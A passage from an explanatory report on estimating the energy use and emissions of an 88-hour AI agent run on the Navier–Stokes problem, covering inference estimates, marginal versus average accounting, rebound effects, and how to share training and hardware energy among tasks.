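If the run's 1,000 tonnes of emissions all came from generating electricity at 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average, the run would have used about 2,700 megawatt-hours. That would be an average of 31 megawatts over the 88 hours, or about 21 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens.

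This conversion is unreliable, because the result depends on how the electricity was generated and what else the footprint includes. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) estimates that a typical request to Kimi K3 emits 0.4 grams of CO2 in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas, on identical hardware. The default setting in Sustainable AI Group's dashboard is a data centre that burns gas on site, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 1,000 tonnes would mean only about 1,600 megawatt-hours. Any emissions from training the model or making the chips would lower the electricity estimate further, because they would account for part of the 1,000 tonnes.

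An order-of-magnitude estimate of 1,000 tonnes is also imprecise, since it could mean anything from about 300 to 3,000 tonnes. At 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that range corresponds to roughly 850 to 8,500 megawatt-hours.

For inference alone, 2,700 megawatt-hours is probably too high. It would mean about 3 kilowatts for each of the 10,000 agents, or one and a half of Wickham's chips per agent for the entire 88 hours. That is possible if the model was very large and the agents spent most of their time reading, and Hausfather's range of 5.5 to 26 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens includes 21. But OpenAI would have had to use its chips quite inefficiently, or the agents would have had to read far more than their long stretches of writing suggest. The figure of 1,000 tonnes is easier to believe as a footprint that also includes training and hardware.

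### Comparing the estimates

The table below converts each estimate to the same units. The last column shows the emissions from electricity at 0.37 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so that readers can compare the other estimates with Charpenay's.

| Estimate | Kilowatt-hours per million output tokens | Megawatt-hours | Tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickham's Kimi K3 rate, corrected | 0.10 | 13 | 5 |
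| Wickham's Kimi K3 rate, as published | 0.14 | 18 | 7 |
| 50 agents per chip | 0.27 | 35 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's rate for GPT-4o | 0.6 | 78 | 29 |
| Round figure | 1 | 130 | 48 |
| Wickham's energy per dollar | 10 | 1,300 | 480 |
| Hausfather's agent sessions | 13 | 1,700 | 630 |
| One agent per chip | 13.5 | 1,760 | 650 |
| Charpenay's footprint, if all electricity | 21 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| The o3 method, at $6.5 million | 25 | 3,200 | 1,200 |

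The estimates form two clusters. The five lowest, at 130 megawatt-hours or less, assume that many requests share a chip and that reading input uses little energy. The five highest, at 1,300 or more, are based on a price, a carbon figure, one chip per agent, or a coding agent's repeated rereading of its context. No estimate falls between the clusters, but the true figure may well. A range of 100 to 1,000 megawatt-hours corresponds to about 18 agents per chip at the low end and about 2 at the high end. The low end requires efficient chip sharing and a model not much more demanding than today's, while the high end fits a very large model or a literal reading of "millions of dollars".

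The unknowns matter to very different degrees. From largest to smallest effect, they are:

1. How many agents shared a chip. Going from 150 to 1 multiplies the result by 150. Adolf describes a similar effect in ordinary use, where energy per token can rise or fall tenfold with the number of users.
2. How much the agents read. If they worked like Hausfather's, and rereading a cached token takes a fiftieth of the energy of writing one, rereading alone would add about 5 times the energy for writing. If they mostly wrote, it might add less than 10%.
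3. The size of the model. Going by CLEER's averages, moving from a company's lighter models to its most capable ones multiplies the energy by about 4, and the internal model could be larger than anything OpenAI sells.
4. Which work belongs to the proof. Including the tokens from all the other problems multiplies the total by 2.3.
5. The efficiency of the building. Replacing Wickham's PUE of 1.25 with the 1.45 that CLEER assumes for an average American data centre adds 16%.

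These effects overlap, so multiplying them all would exaggerate the uncertainty. For example, a larger model and a longer context both reduce the number of agents that fit on each chip. If OpenAI published the number of chips used for Navier–Stokes and their average power, nobody would need to estimate the first three.

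## A task's share of the total and the difference it makes

The chips used for the 88-hour run consumed an estimated 100 to 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have saved that much by cancelling the run, because the chips might have sat idle, still drawing power, or worked on something else.

Life-cycle assessment calls these two ways of counting attributional and consequential. Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, explains that an attributional assessment estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates how making and using the product changes those burdens. For electricity, an attributional assessment uses average energy, a task's share of the total, and a consequential assessment uses marginal energy, the change in the total that the task causes.

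Ekvall gives the example of a Swedish plant that burns fuel to produce both heat and electricity. An attributional assessment of the heat divides the plant's emissions between the two products. A consequential assessment counts the plant's emissions and subtracts the emissions avoided because other power stations can generate less, so the result can be negative.

### A data centre with a fixed load

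Suppose a data centre draws 4 megawatts when idle, plus an amount that rises in proportion to its workload and reaches 6 megawatts at full capacity. A task that takes up 5% of the capacity for 10 hours has a marginal energy of 5% of 6 megawatts for 10 hours, or 3 megawatt-hours.

The task's average energy depends on what else the data centre is doing. If the data centre is running at half capacity, including the task, it draws 7 megawatts and uses 70 megawatt-hours over the 10 hours. The task is a tenth of the work, so its share is 7 megawatt-hours.

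| Capacity in use | Total megawatt-hours | Task's average energy | Task's marginal energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 23 | 3 |
| 50% | 70 | 7 | 3 |
| 100% | 100 | 5 | 3 |

Cancelling the task would save 3 megawatt-hours in every case. At half capacity, the average figures for ten tasks of this size add up to the full 70 megawatt-hours, but their marginal figures add up to only 30, because they leave out the fixed load of 40.

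The marginal figure applies only to small changes. If the operator cancelled all ten tasks and closed the building, it would save the whole 70 megawatt-hours, or 7 per task. As Ekvall points out, for someone who can shut down an entire system, the change per unit equals the average.

A single chip behaves similarly. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the energy an H100 chip uses for one decode step, in which a small open model writes one token for every request in the batch. A step took 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 with 256, and the energy rose in nearly a straight line between them, so each extra request added about 0.025 joules. With 10 requests in the batch, the average is about 0.29 joules per request, 11 times what an extra request adds. With 256, the average is about 0.036 joules, only 1.4 times as much as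 an extra request adds.

Average energy per token can also fall while total energy use rises. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) separates the fixed energy of a request from the energy each additional token adds. Suppose the fixed part is 100 joules and each token adds 1 joule. An answer of 100 tokens uses 200 joules, or 2 per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens uses 1,100 joules, or 1.1 per token. The longer answer uses 45% less energy per token but 5.5 times as much in total.

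Wickham set out to estimate the marginal impact of a token, but his figure of 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens is an average, because he divides all of a server's electricity, including what it would draw while idle, by all of its tokens. On his assumption that idle chips draw 30% of their full power, extra tokens on a server that is already switched on would take about 0.064 kilowatt-hours per million, compared with an average of 0.10 once the double counting in his calculation is removed. The average is still the better guide if more tokens eventually mean more servers.

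### What the chips would have done otherwise

The marginal energy of the 88-hour run depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the run used 1,000 chips, each drawing 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The chips would have used 176 megawatt-hours during the run. If OpenAI's chips are busy 75% of the time and Wickham's assumption about idle power holds, the run's average share is about 194 megawatt-hours, because it also includes some of the electricity that chips use while idle.

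If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, they would have used about 53 megawatt-hours anyway. The run added the other 123.

If the chips would otherwise have done other work at full power, the run added almost nothing to electricity use during the 88 hours. This seems to be at least partly what happened, since OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other Millennium problems, where they would also have used electricity. The effect on the total also depends on what happened to the displaced work. If OpenAI dropped it, the total barely changed, but if OpenAI did it later on chips that would otherwise have been idle, the extra 123 megawatt-hours were used then. If the run had displaced a customer's job instead, the customer might have taken it to another company, which would then have used the electricity.

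The third possibility is that the run led OpenAI to order more chips. If it ordered 1,000 more and ran them at full power for five years, they would use 87,600 megawatt-hours, about 500 times as much as the run. Attributing all of that energy to the run would be unfair, since the new chips would spend those years on other tasks. It would also be unusual for one run to lead to an order that large.

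Ekvall handles this problem with probabilities. The lighting in one house is very unlikely to make a utility build a new power plant, but if it does, production rises by far more than the lighting uses. Multiplying the chance by the increase gives an expected one kilowatt-hour of extra production for each kilowatt-hour of demand. The same reasoning works for chips. The run's 88,000 chip-hours equal about 10 chips working for a year. If OpenAI expands in step with demand and keeps its chips 75% busy, it would need about 13 more chips for a year, and they would use about 194 megawatt-hours. That equals the run's average share, so average and marginal energy are the same when capacity grows in proportion to use.

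### The case that the run added almost nothing

Someone might argue that the run used almost no extra electricity because OpenAI had already bought the chips and switched them on. People often treat training as already spent for a similar reason. The argument needs four premises:

1. OpenAI already had the chips and would have kept them on without the run.
2. The chips would have drawn about the same power without the run, either because idle chips draw nearly as much as busy ones or because other work would have kept them busy.
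3. Nobody did the displaced work later or somewhere else.
4. The run didn't affect how many chips OpenAI bought afterwards.

OpenAI almost certainly had the chips already. The agents finished four days after the company heard the rumours that prompted the effort, which was too soon to have bought and installed new hardware.

Idle chips, however, draw much less power than busy ones. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues tested H100 chips at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. A chip averaged 72.5 watts when idle and 668.2 watts in a stress test, so work accounted for 89% of its power at full load. The gap is smaller when a chip has a model loaded. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, idle power made up 24% to 46% of the energy that chips used while serving requests, so the work added more than half. A longer pause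 may not bring the power down either. When Lei and colleagues extended a pause to 34 minutes, the chip's power was still elevated at the end.

The premise is more convincing for an ordinary chatbot question. In Vercellino's tests of online serving, the server's power levelled off at fairly low request rates, so one more question adds very little to a busy server's power use. But thousands of agents writing 130 billion tokens would have filled many batches of their own.

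Idle power isn't a problem for the argument if other work would have kept the chips busy. OpenAI's decision to move agents between problems supports the idea that it would have, because a company with plenty of spare chips could have put more agents on Navier–Stokes without taking any from the other problems. But a company that is short of chips has a good reason to buy more, and large runs add to the shortage. Evidence that the chips would have been busy anyway therefore makes it less plausible that runs like this one have no effect on later orders.

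Ekvall describes two situations in which extra demand doesn't lead to extra capacity. In one, there is a large surplus of capacity that nobody is willing to close. In the other, an expansion goes ahead for political or strategic reasons, whatever the expected demand. An AI company racing its rivals to build as many data centres as it can finance and power could be in the second situation. The electricity used by one run might then have no effect on how much the company builds, although a successful run could still encourage it to build more by showing what large runs can do. OpenAI doesn't discuss chip orders in its announcement, and Ekvall writes that, even with a detailed model, the actual effects of small changes in demand "are and will remain basically unknown".

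A figure close to zero is therefore defensible for the 88 hours if other work would have filled the chips. It is much harder to defend over several years, or for a company's large runs combined.

### The case for a full share

The opposite argument is that companies build data centres to run tasks, so all of the electricity the centres use, including by idle machines, should be assigned to some task. If the fixed load were left out of every task's total because the building would have been there anyway, that load would never be counted. On this view, the Navier–Stokes run should be assigned its full share of the build-out, just like a customer's question.

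Most published figures work this way. Elsworth and colleagues included 0.02 watt-hours for idle machines in Google's 0.24, although Google would have kept those machines in reserve without any particular prompt. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models the AI use of Australian universities and multiplies the energy of every request by Oviedo's factor of 1.31, which includes about 8% for uneven demand and 10% for spare capacity. The model therefore assigns a question asked at three in the morning some of the energy used by spare machines, even though the question doesn't make a company keep those machines for the afternoon. The 8% and 10% are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any company.

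Shares of this kind are useful for accounting because they can add up to the total, though they don't do so automatically. *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* (Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2022) points out that separate assessments of diesel fuel, a truck and a waste-collection service could all count the same diesel. Likewise, separate assessments of an AI-written proof, the model that wrote it and the data centre could all count the same electricity. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the shares can add up within one company if it decides which products to assess and applies the same rules to all of them. OpenAI could do this for its own tasks.

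But a task's share of the electricity can differ from the amount that cancelling it would save. In the data centre at 10% of capacity, the task's share was 23 megawatt-hours, but cancelling it would have saved only 3. A task's share can also change while the task stays the same. Luo and colleagues calculated fair shares for the same 32 requests in batches of different sizes. When the batch grew from 32 requests to 256, each request's share fell to between 29% and 86% of what it had been, because the fixed energy was divided among more requests.

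Even within a single batch, each request's share of the energy depends on the rule used to divide it. Luo and colleagues used the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing costs. It treats the requests as joining the batch one at a time and assigns each the energy it adds, averaged over all possible orders. In one batch, this rule assigned 127 joules to a request with a long input and a short answer. Dividing the energy by tokens, with output weighted five times as heavily as input, assigned the same request 356 joules. Luo and colleagues also included the chips' idle power in the energy to be shared. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had subtracted it because it doesn't depend on which requests run. The two papers have the same lead author and appeared three months apart, so their different treatment of idle power doesn't necessarily mean that either is mistaken.

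Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, complains that people often use attributional results to choose the best action, although the method in its pure form isn't intended to describe the future. Finnveden and colleagues reply that assessments have other uses, such as finding out which stage of a product's life contributes most. Both points seem right. A company that wants to know which of its services uses the most electricity should calculate each service's share of the total, but to decide whether to cancel one run, it needs to know what its chips would do instead.

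### When cheaper tasks lead to more tasks

Total energy use can also rise while the average energy per task falls, if people respond to cheaper tasks by running many more of them. Economists call this increase in use a rebound effect. When it is large enough to cancel the whole saving, they often call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect more economical use of fuel to reduce consumption.

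The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing. A study of Amazon's early cloud service found an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013. Later studies found values from 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and about 0.5 in another setting. The table below shows what each elasticity would imply if a new technique halved both the energy and the price of a task.

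| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rebound) | unchanged | down 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | down 29% |
| 0.63 | 1.5 times as many | down 23% |
| 0.94 | 1.9 times as many | down 4% |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as many | up 15% |

All the estimates produce some rebound, but only the oldest produces a Jevons paradox. None of these studies is about AI. The table also assumes that price falls in proportion to energy use, which is plausible when a technique saves chip time but not when it saves only electricity. If electricity were a quarter of the cost, as Crooked Timber guessed for OpenAI's data centres, halving the electricity used per task would cut the price by only 12.5%. Total energy use would then fall by about 41%, even at an elasticity of 1.2.

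*State of AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring AI itself. It examines 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Demand responded little to price overall, and many customers kept paying for expensive models that worked better. But the study found some evidence of a Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people used for more tasks and with longer contexts as the price dropped.

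Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford make the best-known case that rebound matters for AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processing units in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though chips were becoming more efficient. Data centres' energy use also rose while their average PUE fell. They argue that per-task figures also miss indirect effects, such as people buying new phones because their old ones can't run Apple's AI features.

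This evidence shows that efficiency gains haven't stopped growth, but it doesn't show that they caused the growth. Companies might have bought more chips in 2024 because models had become more useful. To measure rebound, we would need to know how many chips they would have bought if efficiency had stayed the same. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* also acknowledges that forecasters during the dot-com boom predicted a surge in computing's energy use that didn't happen, partly because they had underestimated efficiency gains. It adds that AI won't necessarily follow the same path.

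*Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the most empirically supported mechanisms behind AI's systemic environmental risks. That seems too strong for AI, since the main evidence is that efficiency and use rose together. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously describes lower prices and growing use as "consistent with" a Jevons-like rebound. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

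That prediction could be right even if elasticities for existing services are low. Those elasticities measure how much more people use a service when its price falls, but they don't capture new kinds of task that a large enough fall can make affordable. The 88-hour run may be an example. At ten times GPT-6 Astra's price, the run's output tokens would have cost $65 million instead of $6.5 million, and OpenAI might not have tried it on the basis of a rumour.

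## How much of the training belongs to a task

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 megawatt-hours for the 88-hour run covers only inference. OpenAI also used electricity to train the model, and the agents couldn't have found the proof without that training. To include the training energy, an analyst needs to know how much was used and what share to assign to the proof.

### What counts as training

In the narrowest sense, training means the final run, which produces the model a company releases. The longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then makes the model more useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it towards the better of two answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct solutions.

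Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from inference. A model has to generate attempts before a program can score them, and the chips that run this step do the same work as chips that generate responses to customers.

Broader definitions of training add failed runs, small experiments, evaluations, and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that models write for use in training. OpenAI launched its effort on the Millennium problems to evaluate a new model, so under these definitions the energy used by the 88-hour run is part of the energy used to develop that model, and later users should be assigned a share of it. An analyst can treat the run as a task that is assigned some of the training energy, or as development whose energy is divided among other tasks, but doing both would count the same electricity twice.

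### The accounts for Olmo 3

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed public accounts. It covers Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first. The researchers measured the chips' power more than once a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2.

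| Work | Chip-hours | Gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1.95 |
| Development | 6.85 million | 8.30 |
| Synthetic data | 4.87 million | 2.03 |
| Total | 13.2 million | 12.3 |

Development here means searches for good training settings, failed runs, tests of different data mixtures, and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed). Development took 82% of the chip-hours, excluding synthetic data, which was generated on a different type of chip that draws about a third of the power. Reporting only the final runs would understate the energy by a factor of about 5, or about 6 with synthetic data included.

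The development share was lowest for pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs were so large. It was above 91% for every later stage. Morrison and other researchers had found a share of only about 50% in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of models with a simpler training process. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages, each of which needs its own experiments. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on a translation model, had already reported that experimentation used more computing than any other phase of the project.

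The 82% depends on a choice to assign all of the development energy to Olmo 3, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant. Some of what the institute learned from its Olmo 3 experiments will presumably help with the next Olmo, just as Olmo 3 benefited from experiments on earlier models.

The Think and Instruct versions raise a similar problem. Post-training the larger Think model took 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as its Instruct counterpart. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning accounted for 87% of that energy, because each attempt averaged more than 10,000 tokens. But both versions started from the same base model, which took 1,515 megawatt-hours to train. Training the Think model therefore used 98 megawatt-hours if we count only its own stages, 856 if we add half of the base model's energy, and 1,613 if we add all of it.

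Published comparisons don't always include the base model's training. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates training time for 234 models, of which 30 build on an earlier model, and for those 30 it counts only the additional training. This avoids counting a base model twice, but it understates the total training behind each model built on one.

### What companies spend on development

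The largest AI companies don't publish accounts like these, so outsiders have used spending as a guide. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing for inference and $5 billion on computing for research and development. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The totals rest partly on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, when the last quarter was still a projection. They leave out what Microsoft probably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

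*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so total R&D compute spending was 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without the family of video models to which that model belongs, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

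Denain and Wu point out that chips spend more time waiting during experiments than during a final run, and a waiting chip draws less power. A dollar spent on experiments may therefore buy less electricity than a dollar spent on the final run. The effect was tiny in the Olmo accounts, where development took 82% of the chip-hours and 81% of the chips' energy.

Newer figures are less detailed. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training its models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, but this figure combines training and inference. Willison complained in February 2026 that even Mistral's environmental report, which he considered the best available,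 didn't separate the two.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. That would mean development uses about two kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour used to answer users. Inference's share may have grown since then as agents have become more common.

### The energy to train one frontier model

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million H100 chip-hours by each chip's maximum draw of 0.7 kilowatts, then by 2.03 to include other computing equipment, by a PUE of 1.2, and by 0.75 because chips rarely draw their maximum. Most of the uncertainty is in the chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI.

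That is five or six times the usual estimates for GPT-4, about 50 to 62 gigawatt-hours. Companies may now use much more. Ostrovsky writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI found that training runs have grown about 40% longer each year since 2020. If both trends had continued for a year after Grok 4, a frontier run would take nearly 870 gigawatt-hours, though this figure is extrapolated from two averages and doesn't describe any actual model.

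How large the 310 gigawatt-hours used to train Grok 4 seems depends on the comparison. Ostrovsky compares it with all the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, including fuel for cars and factories. The same amount would cover just the household electricity of nearly 30,000 American homes for a year.

### The five cars

A much smaller estimate has probably done more to shape public opinion about training. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs and keeps the best, emitted about 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2. That is nearly five times what an average American car emits over its lifetime, including its manufacture.

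Google had run the search. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Strubell's team had assumed that the search used full-size models on typical hardware, but Google had used small stand-in models on efficient chips in an efficient data centre. Patterson's team concluded that the estimate was 88 times too high and the real figure was about 3.2 tonnes. The paper's acknowledgements thank Strubell for her suggestions.

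News coverage had also wrongly described the search as the training of a single model. A search happens once, and anyone who later uses the resulting design can skip it. The number is still cited despite the correction, and some articles have attributed it to GPT-3, which didn't exist in 2019. The Olmo accounts, on which Strubell also worked, are more reliable because the researchers had records of their own experiments and didn't have to guess what they involved.

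### Dividing training among tasks

The simplest rule divides training energy by tokens:

task energy = inference energy + training energy × (task's tokens / model's lifetime tokens)

Suppose training took 100 gigawatt-hours and the model writes 10^15 tokens before the company retires it, which is a million tokens for each of a billion people. A run of 130 billion tokens is 0.013% of that total, so its share of the training energy is 13 megawatt-hours. If the model writes only 10^12 tokens, the same run is 13% of the total, and its share is 13 gigawatt-hours.

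Training adds between 1% and 13% to the estimated inference energy of the 88-hour run in the first case, and 13 to 130 times the inference energy in the second. The result for a short question depends just as much on which case is used. A 500-token answer's share of training energy would be 0.05 watt-hours in the first case and 50 in the second, compared with about 0.3 watt-hours for generating the answer.

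The two token counts in the formula also have to count the same kinds of tokens. In Hausfather's logs of his coding agent, only 0.4% of the tokens were output. If an analyst divided a task's output tokens by a company's count of every token the model read or wrote over its lifetime, the task's share of the training could come out hundreds of times too small.

Training energy can be divided among tasks by revenue or time in service, as well as by tokens. The table below uses the same 100 gigawatt-hours and 10^15 tokens, and assumes that the model earns $20 billion and stays in service for 200 days.

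| Rule | The run's share | Training energy added |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 130 billion of 10^15 | 13 megawatt-hours |
| Revenue | $6.5 million of $20 billion | 33 megawatt-hours |
| Time | 43% of what falls on 88 of 4,800 hours | 790 megawatt-hours |

One argument for dividing training energy by revenue is that companies train models to earn money, so the customers who pay most are most responsible for the training. But the $6.5 million is only what the tokens would have cost at GPT-6 Astra's public price. OpenAI had no customer for the proof and doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize, so the proof earned no revenue and would be assigned none of the training energy. The same rule would assign little or nothing to people who use free chatbots, who make up over 90% of AI users in America according to Ostrovsky.

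Dividing by time spreads the training energy evenly over the model's hours of service, much like the depreciation of a machine. Each hour is assigned about 21 megawatt-hours, which are split among the tasks running in that hour. The run's share is high because the model had no customers yet, so all the training energy assigned to those 88 hours was split among the agents working on Navier–Stokes and the other problems. If the model had been equally busy throughout its 200 days, this rule would give the same 13 megawatt-hours as the token rule.

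A model doesn't need more training to write more tokens, unlike a cow, which needs more feed to give more milk. Tokens therefore lack the physical relationship that ISO 14044 ranks above prices, although they seem to have one. They are still the most practical of the three, since companies already count them and a task's share doesn't depend on who paid or when it ran.

All three rules need a forecast of how people will use the model. A company could avoid this by adding up the energy it spends on development in a year and dividing it among that year's tasks in proportion to their inference energy. If training, experiments and inference each used a third of the company's energy, the total assigned to each task would be three times its inference energy. The estimate for the 88-hour run would rise from 100–1,000 megawatt-hours to 300–3,000. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a chatbot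 message already includes a share of development, which would be about 0.4 watt-hours under the same split. The shares add up to the company's total, but today's tasks are assigned some of the energy used to develop models that don't exist yet.

### Masley's comparisons

The energy used in training can also be divided by the number of users. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Andy Masley argues that training is better compared with making other products that hundreds of millions of people use. He says it looks enormous only because people compare it with things one person does, such as driving a car or taking a flight.

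He uses a high estimate of 15,000 tonnes of CO2 for training GPT-4. That is 75 to 150 grams for each of its 100 to 200 million weekly users, slightly less than the emissions from manufacturing one CD. By his estimate, making all the iPhone 16s emitted about 12 million tonnes, or 800 times as much as training GPT-4. For a current frontier model, he uses 80,000 tonnes, or 89 grams for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

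Masley is right that a training run serving 900 million people shouldn't be compared with one person's flight, just as nobody judges a phone purchase by the emissions from making every phone of that model. But his figures for development look low. He doubled his estimate for GPT-4 to allow for hardware and failed runs, and he cites an older Epoch AI estimate that total development takes a median of 2.2 times the computing of the final run. The newer evidence points to a factor of 4 to 10. Multiplying his 80,000 tonnes of emissions by 5 gives 444 grams per user, and multiplying by 10 gives 889. Those are the emissions of only about three to five CDs, so his conclusion still holds for a product as popular as ChatGPT.

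Each user's share of the training emissions depends heavily on how popular the model is. Masley's worst case divides Grok 4's 154,000 tonnes among about as many users as ChatGPT has, which gives 171 grams per user. If a model with the same training emissions had only 30 million users, each would be responsible for about 5 kilograms. The per-user figure can't be calculated for a model with no outside users, such as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

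Dividing training energy equally among users also hides large differences in how much they use AI. Someone who asks a few questions a week would get the same share as someone who runs coding agents all day, although the second person might use thousands of times as many tokens.

The remaining disagreement is about totals. Masley accepts that training across all AI models may come to use whole percentage points of American electricity. He says this is because training is concentrated in the United States and because AI, unlike most industries, runs entirely on electricity. Comparing emissions with those of iPhones or shoes is therefore a poor guide to demand on the grid.

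### Is training a sunk cost?

Some analysts leave training out, as Wickham did when he estimated the impact of one more token. The company has already used the training energy by the time someone sends a prompt, so not sending the prompt wouldn't save any of it. Leaving training out seems correct for a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question.

The usual reply is that companies wouldn't put hundreds of gigawatt-hours into training a chatbot if they didn't expect people to use it. Each prompt adds slightly to the demand that justifies the next model, just as one run adds slightly to the demand for chips.

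The link is looser for training than for chips, though. A company that serves twice as many tokens needs roughly twice as many servers, but it can serve them all with the same model. Companies also train new models to keep up with rivals, regardless of current demand. Anthropic's filing gives a rough indication of how training grows with use. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the company's revenue rose 14-fold, while its computing expense, which includes inference, rose less than fourfold. An extra task therefore causes some training, but probably less than its proportional share.

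If AI companies split their electricity use equally between training, experiments and inference, figures that count only inference would miss two thirds of it, even added up across every task.

The sunk-cost argument only partly applies to the 88-hour run. OpenAI started training the model on 28 August and heard the rumours that prompted the effort on 1 September, so the run can't have caused the company to begin training. But training was still going on when the agents finished, so only the training up to then was sunk. OpenAI could have stopped there, and the agents' success may have influenced how much more training it did. The proof was also the kind of use OpenAI had in mind, since the company describes helping scientists as a major goal.

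### The model that was still in training

When the first agents started, the model had been in training for only about four days. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training lasted between 90 and 165 days, so OpenAI was probably continuing to train an existing model rather than building a more capable one from scratch in less than a week, though its announcement doesn't say so. If so, the earlier model's training also belongs in the total, shared with any other models that started from the same base.

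OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips it used for the training that began in August. If it used 200,000 H100s, the number Masley gives for Grok 4, they would draw about 256 megawatts, including Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling. Over the eight days to 5 September, they would use 49 gigawatt-hours, at least 49 times the estimated inference energy of the run. Any training after that date may have improved the model but can't have helped with the proof.

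The switch to a later version partway through complicates the accounting only a little. Suppose training the first version used 20 gigawatt-hours, and training the second brought the total to 30. Suppose also that the first version wrote 100 billion of the 300 billion tokens across all problems, including 20 billion of the 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, and that OpenAI never used the model again. All 300 billion tokens relied on the first 20 gigawatt-hours, so Navier–Stokes's share is 130/300 of that, or 8.7. Only the second version's 200 billion tokens relied on the other 10, so its share of those is 110/200, or 5.5. The total is 14.2 gigawatt-hours, compared with 13 if we ignore the switch and spread all 30 evenly across the tokens.

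The task's share of the training energy depends far more on how much the model is used over its lifetime. The agents alone produced 300 billion tokens, so the Navier–Stokes task can account for at most 43% of the model's lifetime output. Its share of 49 gigawatt-hours of training is therefore at most about 21 gigawatt-hours. If the model, or a version with a little more training, goes on to write 10^15 tokens for customers, the share falls to about 6 megawatt-hours. Including experiments in the same proportion as for Olmo 3 would multiply both energy figures by about 5.

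The proof's share of the training energy could therefore be a small fraction of its inference energy or many times more, depending mostly on what OpenAI did with the model after the agents had finished. An estimate of the run's energy is easier to interpret if it lists inference and any share of training separately, and states the number of lifetime tokens assumed in calculating that share.

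## Chips, buildings and power supply

Embodied energy is the energy used to make chips, servers and buildings. Like training energy, it is used before the first task runs, and an analyst has to divide it among all the tasks the equipment will ever run. The number of tasks is easier to forecast than it is for training, because a server lasts a few years and can run for at most 8,760 hours a year.

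### One server for 88 hours

*OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), a paper on simulating data centres, uses the standard rule, in which a task's share depends on how much of the hardware's life it takes up:

task's share = embodied total × hours used / lifetime hours

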